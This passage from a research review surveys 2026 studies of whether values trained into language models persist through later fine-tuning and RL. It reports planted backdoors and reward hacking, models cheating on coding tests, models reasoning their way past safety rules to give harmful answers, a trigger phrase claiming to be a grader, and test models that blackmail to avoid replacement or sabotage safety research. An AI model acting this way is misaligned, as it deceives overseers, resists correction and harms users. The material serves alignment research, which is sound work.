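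Refusal is a harder case because it works much like a backdoor whose trigger is a harmful request. Harmless fine-tuning data doesn't contain that trigger, so refusals should survive if inactivity is enough to protect a behaviour. But they often don't, as Alssum and colleagues found when they trained a model on maths. Harmful requests may look so much like the harmless ones in the data that the habit of answering carries over to them. Some backdoors might survive because their trigger is an odd string of symbols, which looks less like anything in the data.

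### When the model trains on its own answers

A planted trait can also be active during later training, in which case the outcome depends heavily on the trait. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested this on 108 models with planted faults, using seven forms of consistency training. Consistency training pushes a model to respond the same way to related prompts or across repeated attempts. The model's own responses serve as the target, so people don't need to supply correct answers.

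The four faults planted across the models were reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), sycophancy (here, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems), emergent misalignment, and reliance on misleading cues when judging restaurant reviews. The table shows how often each fault shrank, and the average change under the two methods with the largest effects. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model to process a prompt with a biasing cue as it would the same prompt without the cue. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains it to give the same written answer to the prompt with the cue as it would without it.

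| Planted fault | Runs in which it shrank (%) | Change under ACT (points) | Change under BCT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reward hacking | 63 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Misleading cues | 50 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it is uniform. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. When two models of different sizes were given the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Training a model to agree with itself should strengthen a habit it shows every time and weaken one it shows in many different forms.

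A control experiment supports part of this account. Training the models on one of their own answers to each prompt, with no selection for consistency, reduced reward hacking in 70 per cent of runs and left sycophancy about the same. Training a model on its own answers therefore seems enough to weaken a less stable fault, while the growth in sycophancy came from the consistency methods.

The pattern has exceptions. Sycophancy grew by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but hardly changed in the versions Meta had already trained as assistants. In single runs on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking grew instead of shrinking. Earlier researchers had used ACT and BCT to reduce sycophancy, but they started with normally trained models, whose answers to neutral prompts were mostly sound. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic from the start, so training with these methods reproduced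 the sycophancy.

Consistency training also affected a value that nobody had set out to change. On a test of harmful requests, the models' average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale of 0 to 1, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. The test gives low scores to both refusals and useless answers, so part of the rise may come from models answering more competently.

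## Values followed by training that does not reward breaking them

Planted faults are convenient to study, but developers mostly want to know whether good values last. In 2026 several teams taught a model a value, trained it further on something else, and checked how much of the value remained. Most taught the value with synthetic documents, which are articles, stories and reports that another language model writes on request. These resemble ordinary pretraining text and don't show an assistant answering a user.

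The results conflict. In one experiment, a value hardly changed during 728 million tokens of unrelated training, but in another, a value weakened considerably after 2,500 examples.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

The internet contains a lot of writing about dangerous AI, and a model may learn from it how AIs are expected to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about one per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a tempting choice and behaves well. Another model got documents in which the AI behaves badly, and a control got neither.

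The test had 2,671 questions, each offering a good action and a bad one. In one, a model designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to itself. The control chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained on good examples chose it 9 per cent of the time. On 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent.

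All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. Some other models saw the good documents only late in training. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column shows what share of its lead over the control each model kept, which is the gap after post-training divided by the gap before.

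| When the model saw the good documents | Tokens of documents | Before (%) | After (%) | Lead kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (control) | 0 | 44.7 | 41.0 | – |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 12.4 | 81 |
| During midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 20.2 | 54 |
| Just after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 14.4 | 61 |

The prompts in these tests described the model as an AI. When the post-trained models were not given that description, the shares kept were lower, at 61, 28 and 45 per cent, but their ranking was the same.

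The model trained on the documents throughout kept the most, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that early exposure protects what a model learns. But it was trained on eleven times as many documents as the others. Of the two models trained on equal numbers of documents, the one trained on them later kept more. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

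This post-training included about 150,000 safety examples, so it wasn't neutral. Most of these were about toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test questions were about deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch explains why the models that had been taught good behaviour became slightly worse.

Bad examples had a less lasting effect. The model that saw them throughout chose the bad action 51 per cent of the time before post-training but only 27 per cent afterwards, below the control's 41 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Models that saw the bad examples only late in training started at 67 to 74 per cent and ended at about 47 per cent, still worse than the control.

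The team also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, with no safety content. The rates of bad choices stayed close to where post-training had left them, whichever documents the models had seen earlier. This is good evidence of durability, but the models had already seen the multiple-choice data in midtraining, so it may have changed them less than new material would.

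The same documents had a much weaker lasting effect on personality. The models differed on tests of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy before post-training, which removed most of the difference. The documents described AIs making high-stakes decisions, so they affected these traits only indirectly.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment with documents from the same collection. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They midtrained one copy on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, and a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. A third copy had no midtraining.

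They then trained all three copies to reason, using SFT and RL on maths, coding and question-answering tasks. None of this training was about safety, so it was closer to neutral than the post-training Tice and colleagues used.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the questions with no matching documents. All three models also chose the good action much more often than the original models did, which left less room for them to differ.

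On other tests the documents made no consistent difference. OpenAI used seven chat tests, on topics such as deceiving users and following the company's written rules. On five of them, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. The model trained on good examples did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Neither scored below the control on any chat test, so reading about AI alignment may have helped a little whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. On tests of agents, including coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

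OpenAI's results don't establish that the documents ever affected behaviour on the chat and agent tests, so we can't conclude from those tests that the reasoning training erased the value. On the multiple-choice questions, where the documents did have an effect, the scores of the model trained on good examples stayed level or slipped slightly during RL.

Alignment scores rose during RL on every chat test except blackmail, even though RL rewarded only correct answers to maths, coding and reasoning problems. Some of these tests may partly measure skill. For example, a model has to work out which of OpenAI's rules applies to a request before it can follow that rule. The models may also have become better at recognising tests, which OpenAI says future work should control for. Either way, RL for skills did not cause a general decline in measured values.

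### When later training supports the value

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more durable effect, but the later training also taught good behaviour. The Anthropic team prepared four versions of a model in the same class as Claude Haiku, the company's smallest model line. The control had SFT on ordinary chat and agent tasks, with a little safety data. The team first trained the other three on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should behave. One of these then had the same SFT as the control, another had SFT on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and the third had SFT on answers about its own values.

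The team then applied RL to all four versions and tested them during training. The tests included an automated audit, questions about the constitution, and fictional dilemmas in which an agent can blackmail someone or sabotage research to get its way. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage throughout.

However, the RL tasks targeted harmlessness, so they rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents had taught. The control got the same rewards and still didn't catch up, but the result doesn't show that the value would survive RL on mathematics or coding.

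In other experiments, a control nearly caught up. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on 41 million tokens of documents explaining a set of principles, then on between 1,250 and 80,000 conversations that followed those principles. They tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by doing harm. Models trained on the documents behaved better than controls trained only on the conversations, at every amount of conversation data. But for Qwen3 32B, when the conversations included written reasoning, the lead almost vanished at the largest amounts because both versions almost never misbehaved.

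In this case the difference between the model and the control disappeared because the control had learned the same behaviour in a different way. The model hadn't lost anything, although researchers often say that an effect has washed out when such a difference disappears.

Training meant to support a model's values doesn't preserve all of them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, one of which was to be honest. They trained it on documents, then with SFT, then with RL in which another model scored its answers against the constitution. The documents and SFT made the model lie less on a test of factual questions, but by the end of RL it lied about as often as it had before any of this training.

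The model's scores on science questions and on following instructions fell after training on the documents but were close to their original level after RL. In the same training run, its gain in honesty disappeared. The model may have had more relevant practice at the two skills, since the RL also included maths, coding and general chat, and the questions about the constitution may not have resembled the lying test.

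### Values that training never fully taught

A model may also behave badly because its training never taught it what to do in some kinds of situation. In tests published in 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left gaps.

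They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, but in the tests the model was an agent that could read and send email. The team thinks that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

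Adding tool descriptions to some of the chat tasks in the safety training also helped. The model didn't need the tools to answer, but its behaviour on the agent dilemmas then improved faster during RL.

If this diagnosis is right, the blackmail didn't happen because later training eroded a value. A test of the finished model couldn't have shown this, because a value that never applied to agent tasks looks the same as one that later training removed from them. The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour improved during RL even in the control, but this RL targeted harmlessness, so the improvement is little evidence about whether extensive RL on coding and other skills had contributed to the problem.

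### Compassion for animals

Most safety training barely covers animals, so researchers can teach a model compassion for them with little interference from what it has already learned. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught this value to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two ways. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of compassionate answers to users' questions. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

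The measure was ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management. A judge model checks, for example, whether each answer considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful options. These are the scores in per cent.

| How the model learned compassion | Before | After 2,500 instructions | After 5,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8 | 47.9 | 52.2 |
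| Example answers | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.7 |

The model trained on documents started 36 points ahead of the model trained on example answers, but its lead shrank to half a point. Most of the lead disappeared in the first 2,500 examples, when the document-trained model's score fell sharply. Both scores then rose, and the other model almost caught up. The document-trained model also had an advantage at the start because the documents supplied about 5.1 million tokens of training text, against 0.2 million for the example answers.

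A related effect lasted better. In a separate experiment, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans. The difference remained after instruction tuning.

In a follow-up, *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) asked whether the subject of the later training matters. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on 3,000 compassion documents and scored 60.2 per cent on 30 English questions from a newer version of ANIMA. They then trained copies of it on either general helpfulness data or coding data, using SFT with 5,000 examples or RL (GRPO) with 1,500 prompts.

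| Later training | Score after helpfulness data (%) | Score after coding data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.7 | 65.2 |
| RL (GRPO) | 15.4 | 30.3 |

Earlier versions of the paper gave the RL scores as 18.7 and 32.0 per cent. The team recalculated them so that all the scores would cover the same questions.

The compassion score rose five points after SFT on code, which could be chance, and fell 24.5 points after SFT on helpfulness data. How much of the original gain remained depends on what the model would have scored without the documents. In the earlier study, a base model not trained on such documents scored 10.2 per cent, and 17 to 20 per cent after ordinary instruction tuning. If those figures hold for the newer test, the model trained on helpfulness data kept about 40 to 50 per cent of the gain from the documents, and the model trained on code kept all of it.

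Seawell and colleagues suggest that general advice and compassion use overlapping parts of the network, while code mostly uses others, but they did not look inside the models to check. The test's scoring may also explain some of the loss. It gives credit for raising animals' interests when the user hasn't asked about them, so any data that teaches a model to answer only the question it was asked would lower its score. When a farmer asked about wild horses on his land, the model trained on helpfulness data recommended culling and fencing and gave a price per head. The model trained on code also suggested culling, but it mentioned the ethical problems and added fertility control and rehoming.

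The helpfulness data also seems to have made the model less competent. ANIMA's control questions test whether a model limits its concern to things that could plausibly have feelings. The score on these fell from 56 to 22 per cent after helpfulness SFT and rose to 78 per cent after coding SFT. Seawell and colleagues accept that a general loss of ability may explain part of the result.

A second benchmark, on moral reasoning under uncertainty, gives another reason for caution, because the gap between the models varied widely between runs. In one run with 67 English questions, the coding model led the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. In a multilingual run that also included 67 English questions, apparently the same ones, it led on those by only 2.8 points.

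The RL results are even harder to interpret. The two runs differed in their reward models (the systems that score answers) as well as their training data. RL on code halved the compassion score, so training on code doesn't always preserve the value. These results also conflict with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's earlier finding that SFT greatly reduced compassion but RL for general helpfulness did not. Both studies used GRPO and an OpenAssistant reward model for the helpfulness RL, and neither explains the difference.

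### Reinforcement learning with neutral rewards

Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL usually causes less forgetting of skills than SFT does. If the same were true of values, a value should last well through RL unrelated to it.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models not to scheme, and measured scheming by how often a model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. Khursheed and colleagues cite the study's finding that further RL for capabilities weakened the anti-scheming training only slightly.

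Khursheed and colleagues' own experiment gave a mixed result. Their constitution also contained two preferences that are easy to measure, one for six cheeses over six others and one for America. After character training, the models almost always chose the preferred cheese and the American company, which the original model had rarely done. Further RL often eroded the preference for America, whether or not it rewarded breaking the constitution. This happened even when the RL rewarded following the constitution. The preference for cheeses mostly survived.

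The models learned both preferences through the same stages and then went through the same RL, so the stage of training can't explain why the cheese preference lasted better. It may have done so because it covers only twelve named items, while the other applies to companies, politics and much else, but Khursheed and colleagues did not test this.

Baines and colleagues saw a larger loss with their trading clerks. They midtrained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on the charter, then trained it further on cases where the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. After SFT, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control when the charter and the lowest price conflicted. After RL on the same kind of case, without written reasoning, the lead was only 8 points, and all the models chose the cheaper crew slightly more than half the time.

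This is the opposite of what the work on skills would predict, possibly because RL strengthens any method that earns the reward, and comparing prices is much simpler than applying a seven-clause charter. A reward that is neutral between two principles can therefore still push a model towards the easier one. In versions that reasoned before answering, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then still chose the cheaper crew.

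### Why the results disagree

The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Study | How the model learned the value | Later training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens of documents, from the start of pretraining | SFT and DPO with some safety data, then quizzes and code | Multiple choice | 81% of the lead kept, then little change |
| OpenAI | 340 million tokens of documents in midtraining | SFT and RL on maths, code and questions | Multiple choice, chat and agent tasks | Small lead on multiple choice, no consistent lead elsewhere |
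| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about a constitution, then SFT | RL for harmlessness | Agent dilemmas, questions and an audit | Lead kept |
| Schoen and colleagues | Anti-scheming training | RL for capabilities | Covert actions | Slight loss |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 2,500 documents, after instruction tuning | 5,000 ordinary instructions | Written answers about animals | Lead gone |
| Seawell and colleagues | 3,000 documents in midtraining | SFT on 5,000 helpfulness or coding examples | Written answers about animals | Large loss after helpfulness data, none after code |
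| Baines and colleagues | 190 million tokens of documents in midtraining | RL on cases where both principles agree | Choice of crew | 8-point lead, against 34 after SFT |

Tice and colleagues' most durable model was trained on about a thousand times as much text about its value as the compassion models were. Quantity probably matters, but it can't fully explain why some values last, because 3,000 documents were enough for compassion to survive SFT on code.

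Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result differs from Tice and colleagues' because they taught compassion to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues taught good behaviour before the model became one. However, Brazilek and Tidmarsh also ran an experiment that started from a base model, and SFT greatly reduced compassion there too.

The choice of test probably explains more. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 good documents for each of their main test questions, so that test was very close to the training. The models' advantage lasted just as well on questions without matching documents, so they hadn't simply memorised answers, but those questions had the same format and similar themes. OpenAI used documents from the same collection and found a smaller effect on tests that were less similar to them. Multiple choice may also make a value look durable, because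 the model only has to recognise the good option, not think of it. It seemed to have the same effect for general knowledge in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

The kind of document may matter too. OpenAI's documents describe AIs making good or bad choices in particular scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the character of one named assistant, and added stories that narrate the reasons for its decisions. Their documents improved behaviour even in agent dilemmas that the documents didn't cover, while OpenAI's did not do so consistently. OpenAI suggests trying documents about a model's own rules, among other alternatives. But the two companies also used very different RL, so the documents may not explain the difference.

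OpenAI's model was probably larger than Tice and colleagues', but it also saw fewer documents and had a different kind of post-training, so the effect of model size is hard to isolate. Kutasov and colleagues also used a commercial model, and its advantage lasted, so values don't always fade in commercial models.

The studies may differ most in how neutral the later training was. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmlessness, and Tice and colleagues included safety examples, so both gave the value some support. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values lasted in the studies by Kutasov and Schoen because the later RL did not reward the opposite behaviour. That can't be the full explanation, since their own models' preference for America eroded without any reward for abandoning it. They also found that RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which they hadn't designed to reward cheating, made one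 version of their model lie more often.

None of these teams taught a new skill alongside the value and tracked both through the same later training. Kutasov and colleagues came closest, because their documents taught facts about the constitution and a disposition to act on it. They report that RL improved the models' recall of the facts but not their alignment scores on open-ended questions, and they don't know why. Those scores held steady, though, so the value didn't fade.

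## Values followed by training that rewards breaking them

When developers train a model against its own rules, they usually do it by accident. A scoring system may give full marks to a program that cheats on its tests, or a dataset may contain a few examples that break a rule the model learned earlier. In 2026 three teams created this kind of conflict on purpose. Every model they tested learned at least some of the behaviour that training favoured, but the damage to their other values ranged from slight to severe.

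### A few examples against the charter

Baines and colleagues needed only 164 examples that conflicted with the charter to turn GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they trained as a trading clerk, away from it. Those examples made up 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and the rest was neutral between the charter and the lowest price. The team also ran the reverse experiment, in which they trained a model first on text about clerks who maximise profit and then on 164 examples favouring the charter.

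The table shows how often each model made the choice its documents taught when the charter and the price favored different choices. The control model was trained only on unrelated text before the same fine-tuning.

| Documents taught | Fine-tuning examples | Model (%) | Control (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | All neutral | 90 | 37 | 53 |
| The charter | 2% favour profit | 13 | 5 | 8 |
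| Profit | All neutral | 92 | 55 | 37 |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46 | 9 | 37 |

The charter documents had produced a 53-point lead, of which 8 points (15 per cent) remained. The profit-trained model's profit-seeking also halved, but the control's fell just as far, so the profit documents still gave it a 37-point lead. The profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew (46 per cent) more often than the charter's crew (38 per cent), although Baines and colleagues describe both preferences as reversing.

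When scores are near zero, any lead in points has to be small, but comparing odds gives the same ranking. Reading about the charter multiplied the odds of following it by about 15 before the conflicting examples and by about 3 after them. For profit, the multiplier was about 9 both times. This is weak evidence that profit-seeking lasts longer than rule-following, because the same treatment in Gemma 3 27B eliminated the charter lead and also cut the profit lead from 37 points to 6, and because each score comes from a single training run.

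The paper variously gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The lowest figure is probably too small, because the paper also says each of the 164 examples has 300 to 1,200 tokens, which implies a total of 49,000 to 197,000. By any of the three figures, the model had been trained on at least a thousand times as much text about the charter, 47.5 million tokens of documents repeated four times. The fine-tuning also adjusted the model only on the clerk's answers, which make up about 2 per cent of each example, or at most about 4,000 tokens per pass through the data.

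Comparing token counts makes the charter look weaker than it was. The other 8,028 examples, 98 per cent of the total, fitted both "follow the charter" and "choose the cheapest crew", so they gave the model no reason to prefer the charter. The remaining 2 per cent fitted only "choose the cheapest crew". The control, which had never read about the charter, chose the charter's crew 77 per cent of the time after 164 examples favouring it. So a small number of clear examples was enough to teach either principle almost from scratch.

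Training on more documents about the charter helped only a little. A version trained on a billion tokens of them still followed the charter just 17 per cent of the time after training on the conflicting examples. In another run, a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and a tenth favoured profit, and even this balanced mix removed most of the effect of midtraining on the documents.

A value may hold up better if the rest of the fine-tuning supports it. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' experiment, in which an email agent can do harm to avoid being replaced. In their version, they started with nearly 10,000 fine-tuning conversations that followed the model's principles and replaced some with conversations that broke those principles.

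Qwen 2.5 32B, trained on documents about the principles, misbehaved 6 per cent of the time with no opposing conversations. The rate rose to 31 per cent when the share of opposing conversations was 2 per cent, and to 67 per cent, the same as an ordinary instruction-tuned model, when it was 20 per cent. A version trained without the documents misbehaved 44 per cent of the time with no opposing conversations and 65 per cent with a 2 per cent share. The documents lowered the rate by 38 percentage points with no opposing conversations and by 34 points with a 2 per cent share, so most of their benefit remained at that share.

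Qwen 3 32B was much more resistant. Its misbehaviour returned to the ordinary level of 51 per cent only when 80 per cent of the conversations broke the principles. Two models of about the same size can therefore differ greatly in how much contrary training they withstand.

### Knowing the rules and acting on them

The charter-trained model retained its knowledge of the charter after fine-tuning on the 164 conflicting examples. Baines and colleagues compared versions with and without this fine-tuning on a quiz of 98 multiple-choice questions, 14 on each of the charter's seven clauses. They also asked each version to explain how it would pick a crew, and checked whether the charter's rules affected its advice on unrelated questions, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses. The two versions scored almost the same on all three tests.

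One group of questions tested preferences rather than memory. In one, a company's fairness policy gives the next order to one supplier even though another is cheaper. The version that now mostly chose the cheaper crew still sided with the rule about as often as the other version did.

The conflicting examples may have changed only how the model assigns crews, or they may have changed what it does in practical tasks generally without changing what it says in conversation. The tests can't show which, because the team tested this model on only one task in which it had to act.

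The model still used the charter to some extent. In the main tests, the charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew. When Baines and colleagues varied this gap, the version with purely neutral fine-tuning followed the charter at much the same rate throughout, while the version with conflicting examples followed it much less often as the gap grew.

A developer would not have discovered the change by asking the model about its rules. Baines and colleagues point to a similar case at Anthropic, where Qi and colleagues trained a model to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to get reward but looked like an ordinary model in conversation.

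### The same test on a programming language

Baines and colleagues' invented language, Python 4, provides a rough comparison for skills. The documents taught eight main coding rules. The fine-tuning programs then used only four of them and never broke the other four, which included writing AND and OR in capitals and putting underscores in large numbers. This training was therefore neutral toward those four rules, and much gentler than the 164 examples that went against the charter.

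Even so, the models followed the four missing rules less often as fine-tuning went on. The table shows the percentage of test problems in which they used the rule that applied.

| Model | Tokens about Python 4 | Before | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 47.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 59.6 | 59.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 74.6 | 67.8 | 49.6 |

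Control models almost never used these rules, so the baseline is close to zero. By the end, the models had kept about 19, 41 and 66 per cent of what they had learned. The larger models kept more, but they had also been trained on more text. When all three were trained on the same 40 million tokens, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma kept the most, about half, and GLM-4.5-Air kept only about a quarter.

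The models became better at solving Python 4 problems over the same period. They mostly solved them without using the missing rules, for example by multiplying matrices with ordinary lists instead of the language's special operator. The change in use also varied widely from rule to rule. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of capitalised AND and OR fell from 65 to 22 per cent, while use of underscores rose from 57 to 63 per cent.

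This may not count as losing a skill, since a model might remember a rule without using it. But the charter experiment has a close counterpart. Two of the charter's seven clauses never decided a case in the fine-tuning examples. After 8,192 examples that all favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly in 53 per cent of the cases that depended on those two clauses, compared with 19 per cent for the control.

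The model followed the unpractised coding rules and the unpractised charter clauses about half the time. The coding rules led the control by 50 points and the charter clauses by 34, but the coding rules were tested after far less fine-tuning. This is the closest the paper comes to a matched comparison, and it gives little support to the idea that skills are much more durable than values.

Baines and colleagues report no run in which a few fine-tuning examples broke the Python 4 rules, so the fall from 90 to 13 per cent has no equivalent for skills.

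### Rewarding harmful answers

RL only strengthens what a model already produces, so a model that almost never breaks a rule will rarely earn a reward for breaking it. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether this protects a value. They took the versions of gpt-oss-20b they had trained on a five-rule constitution and rewarded them for breaking its rule against helping anyone cause serious harm.

The training rewarded the models for complying with harmful requests only when these were rewritten as maths problems. For example, a request for ways to make something dangerous at home became a problem about maximising yield with household materials. The training penalised the models for complying with the same request in plain words. In some runs, the team also kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on all other requests.

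The table shows the percentage of 313 new requests, all in the maths form, that got a seriously harmful answer. A range gives the spread between models or runs.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 82 | 92 |
| Character-trained | up to 1.4 | 60 | 85–91 |
| Original, constitution also rewarded | 8 | 67 | not run |
| Character-trained, constitution also rewarded | up to 1.4 | 16–32 | 57–73 |

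Character training slowed the change but did not stop it. After 60 steps, the character-trained models were 22 points behind the original, and after 120 steps they had nearly caught up. Rewarding models for following the constitution elsewhere slowed the change much more, though the rate was still rising steeply at the end.

The delay is poor evidence that the value itself slowed the change. Khursheed and colleagues character-trained another model on the same constitution with the rule against harm removed. After 60 steps, it gave harmful answers to 59 per cent of the requests, compared with 55 to 64 per cent for the models that had the rule. Something else in the character training caused the delay. It may have been the general habit of checking requests against written rules, but the team did not identify the cause.

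In another control, the team replaced the disguised harmful requests with harmless ones. The character-trained models' rate of harmful answers still rose to about 8 per cent, the original model's starting rate. Most of the extra protection from character training therefore disappeared even though this training did not reward breaking the rule.

### Reasoning around a rule

gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes the change easier to follow. By the end of the RL, the character-trained models had usually found a reason why their rules did not apply. One model, asked about making a shiv, reasoned that it was "just a small weapon". Reasoning of this kind came before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, against 34 per cent for the original model, which often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem.

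Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to narrow their rules, not forgotten them. To check, they gave some of the models the full constitution and told them to consider it. This lowered the rate of harmful answers in all twelve runs, but most of the damage remained. If forgetting had been the main problem, supplying the text should have undone much more of the damage.

The models may have reasoned this way because character training had taught them to consult their rules, while the later reward depended only on the final answer. A model can earn that reward by no longer checking the rules or by checking them and reaching a different conclusion, and these models mostly kept checking. This could help a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, because reasoning that justifies breaking a rule is easier to notice than reasoning that never mentions the rule.

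The reasons given for the rules made little difference. One constitution listed the rules without explanation, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third based them on a wish for America to succeed. Models trained on each of the three gave harmful answers at similar rates and argued their way past the rule about equally often. This is a narrow test of whether explanations help, since few developers would justify a rule against violence by national advantage.

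### How much damage spreads

Khursheed and colleagues ran a second experiment in which RL rewarded cheating on coding tasks. They measured the effect with new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, despite their rule against gaming evaluations.

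The team then added questions about the constitution to the training, including some about gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the rules. The answers to these questions made up about a quarter of the text the models produced in training, but the models cheated no less on the coding tests. Practice at following the rules in conversation did not carry over to writing code. Baines and colleagues found the same gap between what their clerks said and what they did.

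The rule held up better on writing tasks, in which the model is asked for something like a thank-you note and told that the grader will count certain words. Even after the training that rewarded cheating on code, the character-trained models gamed these tasks about half as often as the original model did.

Honesty also lasted fairly well. After the RL that rewarded harmful answers, the original model lied more on a test of factual questions, while the character-trained models lied barely more than before. Character training itself had hardly changed how often the models lied, so it seems to have protected their honesty without improving it. As in the runs without an opposing reward, the models' taste in cheese mostly survived and their preference for America often weakened.

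The training did weaken other values. In tests where an agent can leak secrets or do other harm to reach its goal, every model behaved worse after the RL that rewarded harmful answers, and slightly worse after the RL that rewarded cheating.

The harmful behaviour stayed contained partly because the training penalised harmful answers to plainly worded requests. In a separate run on the original model, the trigger was a message in which the user claimed to be grading the model. Midway through training, the model also answered up to a third of harmful requests that lacked this message. By the end, it answered 96 per cent of harmful requests with the message and under 1 per cent without it, probably because the penalties taught it to refuse when the message was absent.

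Skills declined only slightly, with lower scores on following instructions after the RL that rewarded harmful answers and on science questions after the RL that rewarded cheating. Both experiments used a single model of modest size. They also applied unusually strong pressure, since half the requests in the first carried the trigger and every coding task in the second was open to cheating.

### Emergent misalignment

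Training that favours one bad behaviour can also lead to others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on topics unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where models began trying to sabotage safety research at about the point when they learned to cheat on coding tasks.

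Both findings mean that a model can lose a value even when no training example contradicts it. One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that examples of bad behaviour in one field make a generally bad character more prominent.

If bad behaviour can spread in this way, good behaviour might too, and it might then be harder to train away. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They gave a model RL in which 5 per cent of the data rewarded fifteen good traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and the rest was the company's standard mixture. They then fine-tuned both this model and a version that had not been through the RL to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice.

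The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Test | Without the RL | With the RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The version without the RL is a clear case of emergent misalignment, because the fine-tuning was about medicine but scores fell most on questions about alignment. In the version with the RL, scores fell most on the two medical tests. The RL did little to stop the model from learning the bad medical behaviour, but it greatly reduced the spread to other areas. On average, it reduced the fall in scores by 0.07 on the medical tests and by 0.26 on the other three.

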